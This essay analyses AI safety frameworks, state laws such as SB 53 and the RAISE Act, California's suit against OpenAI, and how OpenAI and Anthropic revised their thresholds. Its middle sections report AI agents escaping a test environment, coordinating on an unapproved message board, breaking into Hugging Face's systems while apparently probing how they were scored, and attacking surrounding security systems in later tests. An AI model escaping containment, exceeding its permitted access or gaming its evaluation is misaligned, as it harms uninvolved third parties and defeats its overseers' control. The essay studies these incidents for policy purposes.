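California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act make some of a developer's promises legally binding. Their main obligations apply to companies that train models with very large amounts of compute and have annual revenue above $500 million.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
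| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Who sets the capability thresholds | The developer | The developer |

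SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A California Legislature analysis confirms that a developer's failure to comply with its own framework is itself punishable. The law defines how much harm counts as a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't set a level of model capability at which the developer must act.

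The RAISE Act leaves the same gap. It requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, as the law firm Davis Polk puts it. In the text published by the New York State Senate, legislators say that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but this statement of intent contains no figure. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the department may consider further reporting and publication requirements, a narrower task than setting thresholds.

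Lawmakers weakened both laws through amendments. The California State Assembly records that amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith. New York cut its penalties from $10 million and $30 million to the present figures, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. If stronger safeguards would cost a company $50 million in delays and lost sales, a single $1 million penalty gives it little reason to adopt them, though damage to its reputation or a later lawsuit might give it more.

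SB 53 does not give members of the public a right to sue a developer for breaching its framework. Someone injured by a model could still bring an ordinary negligence claim and offer the framework as evidence.

Illinois has gone slightly further. A law signed in July 2026 will require large developers to follow their published frameworks from 2028 and pay for an annual independent audit, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditors will check whether a company has substantially complied with the law, including its duty to follow its framework, but the company will still write the framework.

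### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. The suit relies on two laws that are older and broader than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The law of public nuisance covers conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community.

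These are the main allegations in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, with OpenAI's position on each.

| Subject | What California alleges | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | The attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment | Its models did get around the controls; it calls the attack a "warning shot" |
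| Safeguards | OpenAI deliberately removed protections during experiments, and ignored or missed signs of escape for weeks | It has since isolated its tests better and added monitoring |
| Other incidents | OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | According to the complaint, OpenAI supplied this figure itself |
| Honesty | OpenAI misled the public and broke its own internal policies | It has published technical and independent reports |
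| Cooperation | OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | It has engaged "constructively" with the state |

No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law, and the 80 cases are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the cases, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

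OpenAI's past warnings help the state show that the attack was foreseeable. The complaint notes that the company had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A company whose safety framework lists cyberattacks among its main dangers can't easily claim surprise when one happens. But foreseeing cyberattacks in general is different from foreseeing that hundreds of agents would escape from a particular testing environment. The alleged warning signs in the weeks before the attack would be better evidence that the escape was foreseeable, if the state can prove them.

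OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This defense resembles the tug company's. It may show that the problem is hard, which a judge might consider in deciding what was reasonable, but *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that a shared failing is not an excuse. That case concerned negligence, which is not one of California's two claims. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that Florida's suit over harm to ChatGPT users includes negligence, so a court may consider industry custom more directly there.

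California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It is also asking for $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for every violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the penalties would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is trivial for OpenAI, but the total depends on what counts as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. If a judge counted OpenAI's safety statements in a similar way, they could cost it far more than the break-ins.

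### The incentive to be vague

A precise public threshold can become evidence against the company that wrote it. Suppose a developer promises to pause if a model breaks into 20 of 50 test systems, and its next model breaks into 21. The engineers have good reason to think that two of the successes came from memorized answers, so the company doesn't pause, and criminals later use the model in an attack. A victim's lawyer can show that the company broke its promise just by giving the jury the promise and the score. If a rival had promised to respond "appropriately" to "significant" capabilities and made the same decision, the lawyer would need experts to argue about what those words mean. The first company might also owe a penalty under SB 53, while the rival probably would not.

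Stating risks as numbers could be even more awkward. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Hand suggested that a defendant is negligent if taking a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a company estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that its model will lead to a $50 billion attack, and could prevent the attack by spending $2 million on safeguards. P × L is $5 million, which is more than B, so by this formula the company is negligent if it does not spend the money. A company that publishes a risk estimate gives plaintiffs its own figures for P and L. Jurors may also object to the company having made the calculation at all. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors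 tended to punish companies for having weighed the cost of safety against lives.

Claimants have begun to use AI companies' own statements against them. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' warnings to show that they knew of the danger. One is Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that AI will go "really, really badly". Another comes from a filing Anthropic had made with the securities regulator two days earlier. Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes an earlier case, in which a man in Hawaii asked a court to make OpenAI implement measures that it had publicly endorsed and restore an old promise to spend 20 per cent of its resources on safety research.

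Some of the companies' choices fit this incentive. xAI dropped its last numerical limits six months after SB 53 took effect, and Anthropic does not commit to its more demanding recommendations. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for "specific regulatory obligations", while its Preparedness Framework still contains the practices that go beyond the law. But all three choices also have innocent explanations. For example, a separate legal document is easier for regulators to use. No company has said that it made its thresholds vaguer to avoid lawsuits.

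Vague thresholds also carry legal risks. A company that set a precise threshold and kept to it has good evidence that it took care, but if the threshold is a word like "significant", a jury may read it more strictly than the company did. Securities law also requires public companies to disclose their main risks. Developers that expect to want exceptions to their own rules therefore have the most incentive to be vague, though they also have the greatest need for precise rules.

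### Safe harbors

A safe harbor is a rule that protects companies from some lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. Since 2018 Ohio has offered one to companies that suffer data breaches. A company can defend itself against certain claims by showing that its security program reasonably conformed to a recognized standard, such as one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a safe harbor for AI developers, the RISE Act. It would have protected them from some claims over errors made when professionals such as doctors and lawyers used their products, as long as the developers published certain information about their models.

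Such protection would let a developer publish a precise threshold without fearing that every close decision would end up in court. The main objection is that an injured person might receive no compensation. Another is that Ohio's standards come from outside bodies, while AI developers write their own thresholds. If following any published threshold were enough, a developer could protect itself by choosing one that its models would not reach for years.

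Medical device law shows what a regulator might reasonably demand in return for protecting a company from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over devices that the Food and Drug Administration had approved through its strictest process. The patient in that case could not sue over the design of a catheter that had burst in his artery. The Court noted that the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application under that process. California and New York do not require any official to approve an AI developer's thresholds.

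Legislators could instead protect only the documents. In federal court, if a company fixes a dangerous staircase after an accident, the victim generally can't use the repair to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. A similar rule could stop claimants from citing a threshold as proof of what the law required, but it should still let them cite it as proof of what the company knew. Under a broader rule, DuPont could have kept its guideline out of court.

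A reasonable middle course would be for courts to presume that a developer took care if it followed a threshold that an independent body had judged strict enough. Claimants could still try to prove otherwise, for example by showing that the developer had hidden a test result. This would give developers a reason to set precise thresholds without letting them choose their own level of protection. The independent body would need the competence and staff to review every developer's thresholds.

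### Common thresholds

If a government set the same thresholds for every developer, no company would create evidence against itself by writing its own, and none would lose business by being stricter than its rivals. A claimant could also argue that a violation was negligence in itself, as in the unlabeled poison case, if the threshold was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

Choosing the number would be difficult, since a legislature would have no more data on the worst harms than developers do. States might also choose different thresholds. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 to discourage state regulation of AI, and Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes it as a threat to SB 53. A single federal threshold would avoid conflicting rules. But if Congress made it a developer's entire duty,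 as courts have done with radiation limits, someone injured by a model just below the threshold would be in the same position as the pipefitter. Making it a minimum would preserve such claims but give developers less certainty.

As a more modest remedy, regulators could let developers choose their own thresholds but require each framework to name the tests, the cutoffs and the person who decides. A vague framework would then itself break the law. California has yet to settle how detailed frameworks should be, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Such a rule would make frameworks easier to compare and enforce. Developers could still set precise thresholds that are far too lenient, but critics could at least see the numbers and argue for lower ones.

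## Whether AI thresholds can be fixed before deployment

A rule requiring frameworks to name their tests and cutoffs would have to allow frequent updates, because developers have revised nearly every part of their frameworks since 2023. A threshold has four parts, some of which have lasted better than others: a harm to avoid, a definition of the capability that could cause it, a test with a cutoff, and the safeguards required once a model reaches that cutoff.

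| Part of the threshold | Example | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | OpenAI's figure of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Unchanged since December 2023 |
| Capability definition | Anthropic's threshold for models that can replicate themselves | 13 months |
| Capability definition | Anthropic's February 2026 wording of its threshold for automated research | Five weeks |
| Test and cutoff | Anthropic's sixfold safety margin | 13 months |
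| Safeguards | Anthropic's 2024 rule on which insiders its security must stop | Seven months |

### Harms and definitions

OpenAI's 2023 framework covered risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm "many individuals". The 2025 version kept the dollar figure and replaced "many" with thousands. A developer can choose how much harm a framework should cover without knowing how future models will work, so a new model doesn't make that choice out of date.

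The list of risks that might lead to such harm has been less stable. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to its research list, partly because fully studying the subject requires classified information. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research blog of the policy institute GovAI, Williams and Freund write that Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks from its policy in February 2026 without explaining why. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks are unlikely to end in catastrophe.

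Capability definitions have changed more. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, which roughly means that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and keep running without human help. Reaching it would have triggered stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", which leads only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought such a model would need ASL-3 protections. OpenAI made a similar change six months later, moving replication to the research list, which has no thresholds. In 2023 it had rated a model Critical if the model could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild".

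Other revisions made a threshold easier to reach. In 2023, OpenAI counted a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets. In 2025 OpenAI changed "all software projects" to "many hardened real-world critical systems" and kept the alternative criterion of a new kind of attack. Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system would have fallen far short of "all software projects".

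The definitions for biological weapons changed in the opposite direction. In 2023, a model was Critical if it could help anyone, even someone with no scientific training, make a known weapon. Under the 2025 text, a model with only that ability is rated High. Developers therefore haven't weakened every definition, but a reader of the 2023 framework could not have predicted which models would count as Critical in 2026.

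### Tests and margins

Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold buffer between its current models and the next threshold. The buffer was in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In the company's later example of a normal year, effective compute grows 9-fold, so a sixfold buffer would last:

log 6 / log 9 = 0.82 years, or about ten months

If the pace of progress doubled, to 81-fold a year, the same buffer would last about five months. A developer that sets its margin as a fixed multiple therefore has less time to prepare when progress speeds up, even though it needs more time then.

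In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying the size of the buffer, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine it. It also dropped a rule about how much computing power to use for elicitation, and replaced its prespecified tests with a requirement to argue that each model was far enough below the thresholds. It extended one of the maximum intervals between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced staff to test often rather than thoroughly. In March 2025 it abandoned a promise to write the tests for each safety level by the time it was developing models at the level below.

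Anthropic had good reasons to doubt the number six, but it could have kept it as a minimum and used a larger buffer when the evidence justified one. Outsiders can check much less under its general requirement to estimate future progress informally. The case for replacing particular tests is stronger. OpenAI is already retiring some of those it used on Astra, and a company that had to keep them until its next policy review would make decisions using tests it knew were poor.

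### Safeguards

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security requirements. Previously, the only insiders Anthropic did not have to show it could stop from stealing a model were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The change extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised.

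Anthropic argued that the relevant biological threat required many people to have access to an unguarded model. It considered this more likely to happen if someone found a prompt that defeated the safeguards everywhere than if an employee stole the weights, which few employees could do. The argument is plausible for a thief who keeps the model, but one who published the weights would give everyone unguarded access. The timing also makes the change hard to judge from outside. Anthropic may have realized either that the old standard was badly designed or that it couldn't meet the standard by launch day, and the published text would look the same in both cases.

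The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Under the old policy, Anthropic said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if they didn't. The new policy removed that language and moved protection against theft by the most capable states from the company's own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic weakened only its promises about future safeguards, not the safeguards it already had, and it had never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards it dropped.

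### OpenAI's rules for a Critical model

OpenAI's 2023 and 2025 frameworks would each have restricted a Critical model, but in different ways.

| | 2023 text | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Further development | Only if safeguards reduce the risk to High or below, though safety work may continue | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for Critical models |
| Release | Only if safeguards reduce the risk to Medium or below | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
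| How to check the safeguards | Run the capability tests again with the safeguards in place | Assess how well each safeguard works |
| Misaligned behavior | "Dependable evidence" that the model won't begin Critical-level tasks unless told to | Safeguards must cover misalignment as well as misuse |

The 2023 text included a hypothetical case that resembles Astra's. OpenAI's staff discover a better way to prompt a model and forecast that its successor will reach Critical for cybersecurity within six months. The forecast alone leads OpenAI to stop training the successor until it has safeguards that will keep the risk at High or below. An outside auditor also confirms that the safeguards work, if OpenAI can find a qualified one.

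OpenAI announced its restrictions for Astra only after it had tested the model and could not rule out that it had reached the Critical threshold. The 2025 framework also covers models that OpenAI only expects to reach that threshold, but by August 2026 the company had not published the safeguards they would need.

The 2023 text set a clearer standard for release. A Medium model could make attackers more productive, for example by more than halving the time needed for key tasks, but could not find and exploit valuable flaws in hardened targets on its own. The ordinary version of Astra, which refuses most such work, might have passed. The version for vetted defenders would have been less likely to pass, although OpenAI had noted that restricting a model to trusted users might count as a safeguard. OpenAI might therefore have been able to release Astra under either text.

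In 2025 OpenAI called its earlier practice of retesting models with safeguards in place "flawed". Checking each safeguard separately is better science, because refusals can hide what a model can do. But OpenAI now requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" risk, which is a matter of judgment, whereas it had previously promised to reduce the risk to a level it had described in advance.

OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not do so in time. It announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026, 11 days after its public warning about Astra, and ruled on Astra two weeks later using the 2025 definition. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building. According to Axios, OpenAI said its new safety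 measures were part of a broader tightening and not just a reaction to the break-in.

The 2025 text still appears to be the current version in early December, but OpenAI's practice now goes beyond it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new safety cases and a review before a model may move from research to internal use, and from there to public release.

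The 2025 halt rule did settle in advance what OpenAI would do until it could say what would make a Critical model safe. A company can set such a default without predicting future technology. Keeping to it is difficult, as OpenAI's partial pause on Astra showed.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Under a typical safety framework, a company tests a model, decides whether it has crossed a threshold, and adds safeguards before release. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models did real damage during testing, before the company had reached the last step.

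OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which AI agents try to exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they got out and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company uninvolved in the test. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

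According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company was not monitoring the model at the time because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the internal work it considered most dangerous, such as major training runs, and left out some other runs in which models used tools. It therefore based its precautions on an estimate of the model's abilities, although the evaluation was meant to measure those abilities.

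OpenAI later tested the safeguards on its public products at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in. If so, the company already had adequate protection but was using it only on released models. Its 2025 framework has the same gap. For a model at the High level in cybersecurity, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", but this requirement doesn't mention evaluations. OpenAI may choose to apply the framework earlier if it forecasts severe risk, but a company that underestimates a model is unlikely to make that forecast.

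Axios reported that after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

OpenAI has since built a test based on the incident. The test gives a model the hardest ExploitGym tasks and checks whether the model attacks the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a note saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

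A developer can avoid relying on its own estimate by treating each new model as dangerous until testing shows otherwise. OpenAI now thinks that frontier models should train with no live internet access, and it monitors every internal deployment in which they use tools. These precautions don't depend on a model's score, so the company can put them in place before it knows the score. The drawback is that they also restrict models that turn out to be harmless. That may be unavoidable during testing, because a developer has to choose precautions for a test before it has the result.

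### The pauses of 2026

Leading developers slowed their work several times in the second half of 2026.

| When | Company | What it held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced in August | OpenAI | Two weeks of training for models meant for release, a larger run until 28 August, and some Astra work | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating |
| Late September to October | OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models | More incidents with agents that had slipped out of control |
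| Reported in November | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | More time needed to meet its safety standards |
| Announced on 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | A wish to improve security and alignment |

The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that the September pause was the second in three months and that OpenAI resumed training with stronger protections and its models cut off from the internet. Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and said no incident had prompted the delay.

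The restrictions on Astra are the clearest case of a company slowing down because of a threshold it had written in advance. But OpenAI was also responding in August to the break-in, which had not been foreseen in any threshold. Anthropic announced its delay less than three weeks after stating that it had met its threshold for automated research, but its policy does not automatically require a delay when that threshold is met.

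These pauses weaken the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to slow down alone. OpenAI paused even though it acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". But the pauses lasted a few months at most, and the companies chose when to stop and when to resume. They show that a leading developer can pause briefly, while Anthropic's worry is about a long pause.

### When rivals do not follow

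OpenAI and Anthropic have both written exceptions that apply when a competitor is less careful. OpenAI's exception allows it to weaken its safeguards if it meets the conditions described earlier, which include making a public announcement. Anthropic's exception has changed with each major version of its policy.

In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless and clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and more capable AI could help to stop it. In 2024 it broadened the exception to cover cases where any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund found this clause in a footnote and conclude that all of the old policy's commitments were conditional in principle. Anthropic promised that if it used the clause, it would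 put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

The 2026 policy reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong promises that it could relax if rivals fell short. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them in certain cases, two of which concern models that have crossed its threshold for automated research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own work as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
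- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match their overall level of protection and delay its work if necessary.
- If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The starting point matters even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose two companies would each accept a six-week delay for better security if the other did too. If both promise to start with the delay and drop it only if the other cheats, both will delay. But neither will delay if each promises to do so only after the other does.

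Anthropic's condition about competitors is also hard to satisfy, because it covers all of them. If four rivals each had an independent 80 per cent chance of having strong protections and proving it, all four would do so only 41 per cent of the time (0.8^4). The condition about a clear lead seems just as unlikely to apply while OpenAI and Google are close behind or ahead. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which case applies. Since April 2026 it has also said that it may pause when none of the cases applies, as it did in November, but that leaves the decision to the company.

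### The case for changing the rules

Developers acknowledged that they set their first thresholds with very little evidence. In 2023 OpenAI described its levels as "speculative" and expected to revise them often. Anthropic wrote its first policy when language models were essentially chatbots. By 2026 models could browse the web, run code and work through long tasks, so some of the original thresholds described the wrong dangers. Keeping a threshold the company knows is misplaced would waste effort on the wrong safeguards.

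Anthropic gave a further reason when it published the February rewrite. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear event that it could use to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead it found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and more powerful models were available by the time the results came in. Anthropic could still take precautions on weak evidence, but it could not expect that evidence to convince its rivals.

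Anthropic doubted that it could meet its future standards alone. It cited a RAND study of how to protect model weights, which found that the highest security level, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its later safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

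The broadest argument is that one company's pause may not make the world safer. If Anthropic stopped and others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. The argument depends on how rivals would respond, and Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen".

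A threshold with severe consequences can also make a company less honest. Williams and Freund report the concern that Anthropic's old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced it to adopt very expensive safeguards or even stop. Any strict rule that a company applies to itself has this serious problem. If admitting danger would cost a company a billion dollars, it will tend to read ambiguous evidence as reassuring. Lower stakes should make candid reports more likely, and Anthropic now promises to say when it thinks a risk is high even if it decides to go ahead.

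### The case against

The objection to letting companies revise their thresholds is that a promise is useful only if it holds when the company would rather break it. If a company can rewrite a threshold whenever a model gets close, outsiders can learn from the threshold what the company currently intends, but very little about what it will do next year.

The timing of Anthropic's revisions gives this objection some force. The company narrowed its ASL-3 security requirements eight days before launching its first ASL-3 model. It also replaced its threshold for automating entry-level research within three weeks of admitting that it had trouble ruling out that Opus 4.6 had reached it. This timing doesn't prove bad faith, because companies now release models so often that almost any revision will fall close to a launch, and people tend to notice a rule's flaws when they first have to apply it.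 But an outsider can't tell whether a revision fixed a flaw or removed an inconvenient requirement, so a company should not be the only judge of its own revisions.

Anthropic's experience also shows that a firm promise can work. The company says its old policy pushed it to develop classifiers that block dangerous biological requests, because it had to have them ready before it could launch certain models. It now hopes that its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, will create the same pressure. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it is failing to meet it, but that the goals are not hard commitments. A team that misses one will have to explain itself publicly, whereas a miss under the old policy could have delayed a product.

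Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the rewrite and became more positive. They see three options that Anthropic had if it couldn't meet its standards in time:

1. Keep the promise and pause, which in the company's view would have cost it its place at the frontier.
2. Keep the promise and use the exception for careless rivals, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its own models added.
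3. Drop the promise, explain why and publish more about the risks.

They prefer the last because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow in practice. They also value the new risk reports, which cover models that Anthropic uses only internally.

They still think dropping the promise makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause by a leading company would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved governments to act, while a report in which the company admits high risk and justifies going ahead will get less attention. They were less worried than some other critics because they had never thought a pause likely. They also fear that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own commitments without publishing anything in return.

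Their preference for honesty is reasonable if Anthropic was certain to break its promise. But a promise with only a 30 per cent chance of holding still offers some protection, and withdrawing it reduces that chance. Breaking a public promise would also have hurt Anthropic's reputation, which might have been enough to decide a close case in favour of keeping it. The pauses later in 2026 suggest that such decisions can be close. Dropping the promise was more honest, but it probably reduced safety, and the new reports make up for that only if someone acts on them.

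### Partial remedies

One way a company can make thresholds harder to change for convenience, while staying free to correct mistakes, is to commit to fixed procedures rather than fixed tests and thresholds. Anthropic's first policy required it to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, and every later version has kept the position while the tests and thresholds around it changed. Procedures last longer because they don't depend on what models can do. Williams and Freund suggest adding more of them, such as a minimum budget or staff for safety goals and Board approval for releasing any model above a certain level of capability. People can follow a procedure correctly and still make a bad decision, but the procedure ensures that particular people have to make it under their own names.

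Advance notice would also help. Anthropic promises to publish a revised policy on or before the day it takes effect, so the notice period can be zero. With a 30-day period, the ASL-3 change of 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 13 June, and Opus 4 would have had to meet the old standard to be released on 22 May, or wait three weeks. A company may need to tighten a rule immediately, as OpenAI did after the break-in, so the delay should apply only to changes that loosen one. If a revision does both, the company could apply the stricter part at once and the rest a month later. For example, Anthropic's new wording for novel biological weapons covers smaller disasters but no longer covers models that help without replacing a specialist.

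Advance notice of a change gives critics time to object, but the company can still ignore them. OpenAI's 2023 framework required staff proposing a change to the framework to give the Safety Advisory Group the evidence for and against it. If a company published such submissions during the notice period, outsiders could at least check whether it had considered the strongest objection.

Outside approval would be a stronger check. Anthropic's Board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before it changes the policy, but the Trust can't veto the change. A regulator or an independent standards body could be given a veto over any revision that loosened a threshold. Companies would probably accept this more readily if it applied to all of them, and OpenAI has asked for something close to it. In September, it called for international standards on what counts as good evidence and how rigorous safeguards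 should be, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. At the end of November, it proposed requiring all leading developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of shared capability thresholds, so that careful companies would not lose business to careless ones, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*.

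OpenAI suggested tracking progress towards these thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, perhaps together with other tests. Any developer can calculate perplexity, and it is less likely to saturate than a biology quiz. But like training compute, it is a poor guide to which dangerous skills a model has, so it could at most show when to examine the model more closely. At that point, OpenAI wants developers to prove first that they can monitor the model's behavior well enough, a requirement that would apply whatever the model's skills.

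Tests will keep changing under any of these arrangements, so developers should report results from the old and new tests side by side for a while. Suppose a developer replaces a test that has a cutoff of 80 with a harder one that has a cutoff of 60, and its next model scores 85 on the old test and 55 on the new one. If it reported only the new score, the model would appear to be safely below the threshold. Reporting both scores would show that changing the test changed the result, and the developer would have to explain why the new test is the better guide.

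OpenAI has already done some of this. When it updated several of its alignment tests in September, it left Astra's original results in the system card, added the new results in an appendix and recorded the date of the change. Companies could do the same with definitions by judging one or two models under both the old and new wording. This takes little extra work, since the evidence about the model is the same. The approach works less well when a company has dropped a test because every model now gets full marks, but the old score would at least show that the model had passed the cutoff before the test was dropped.
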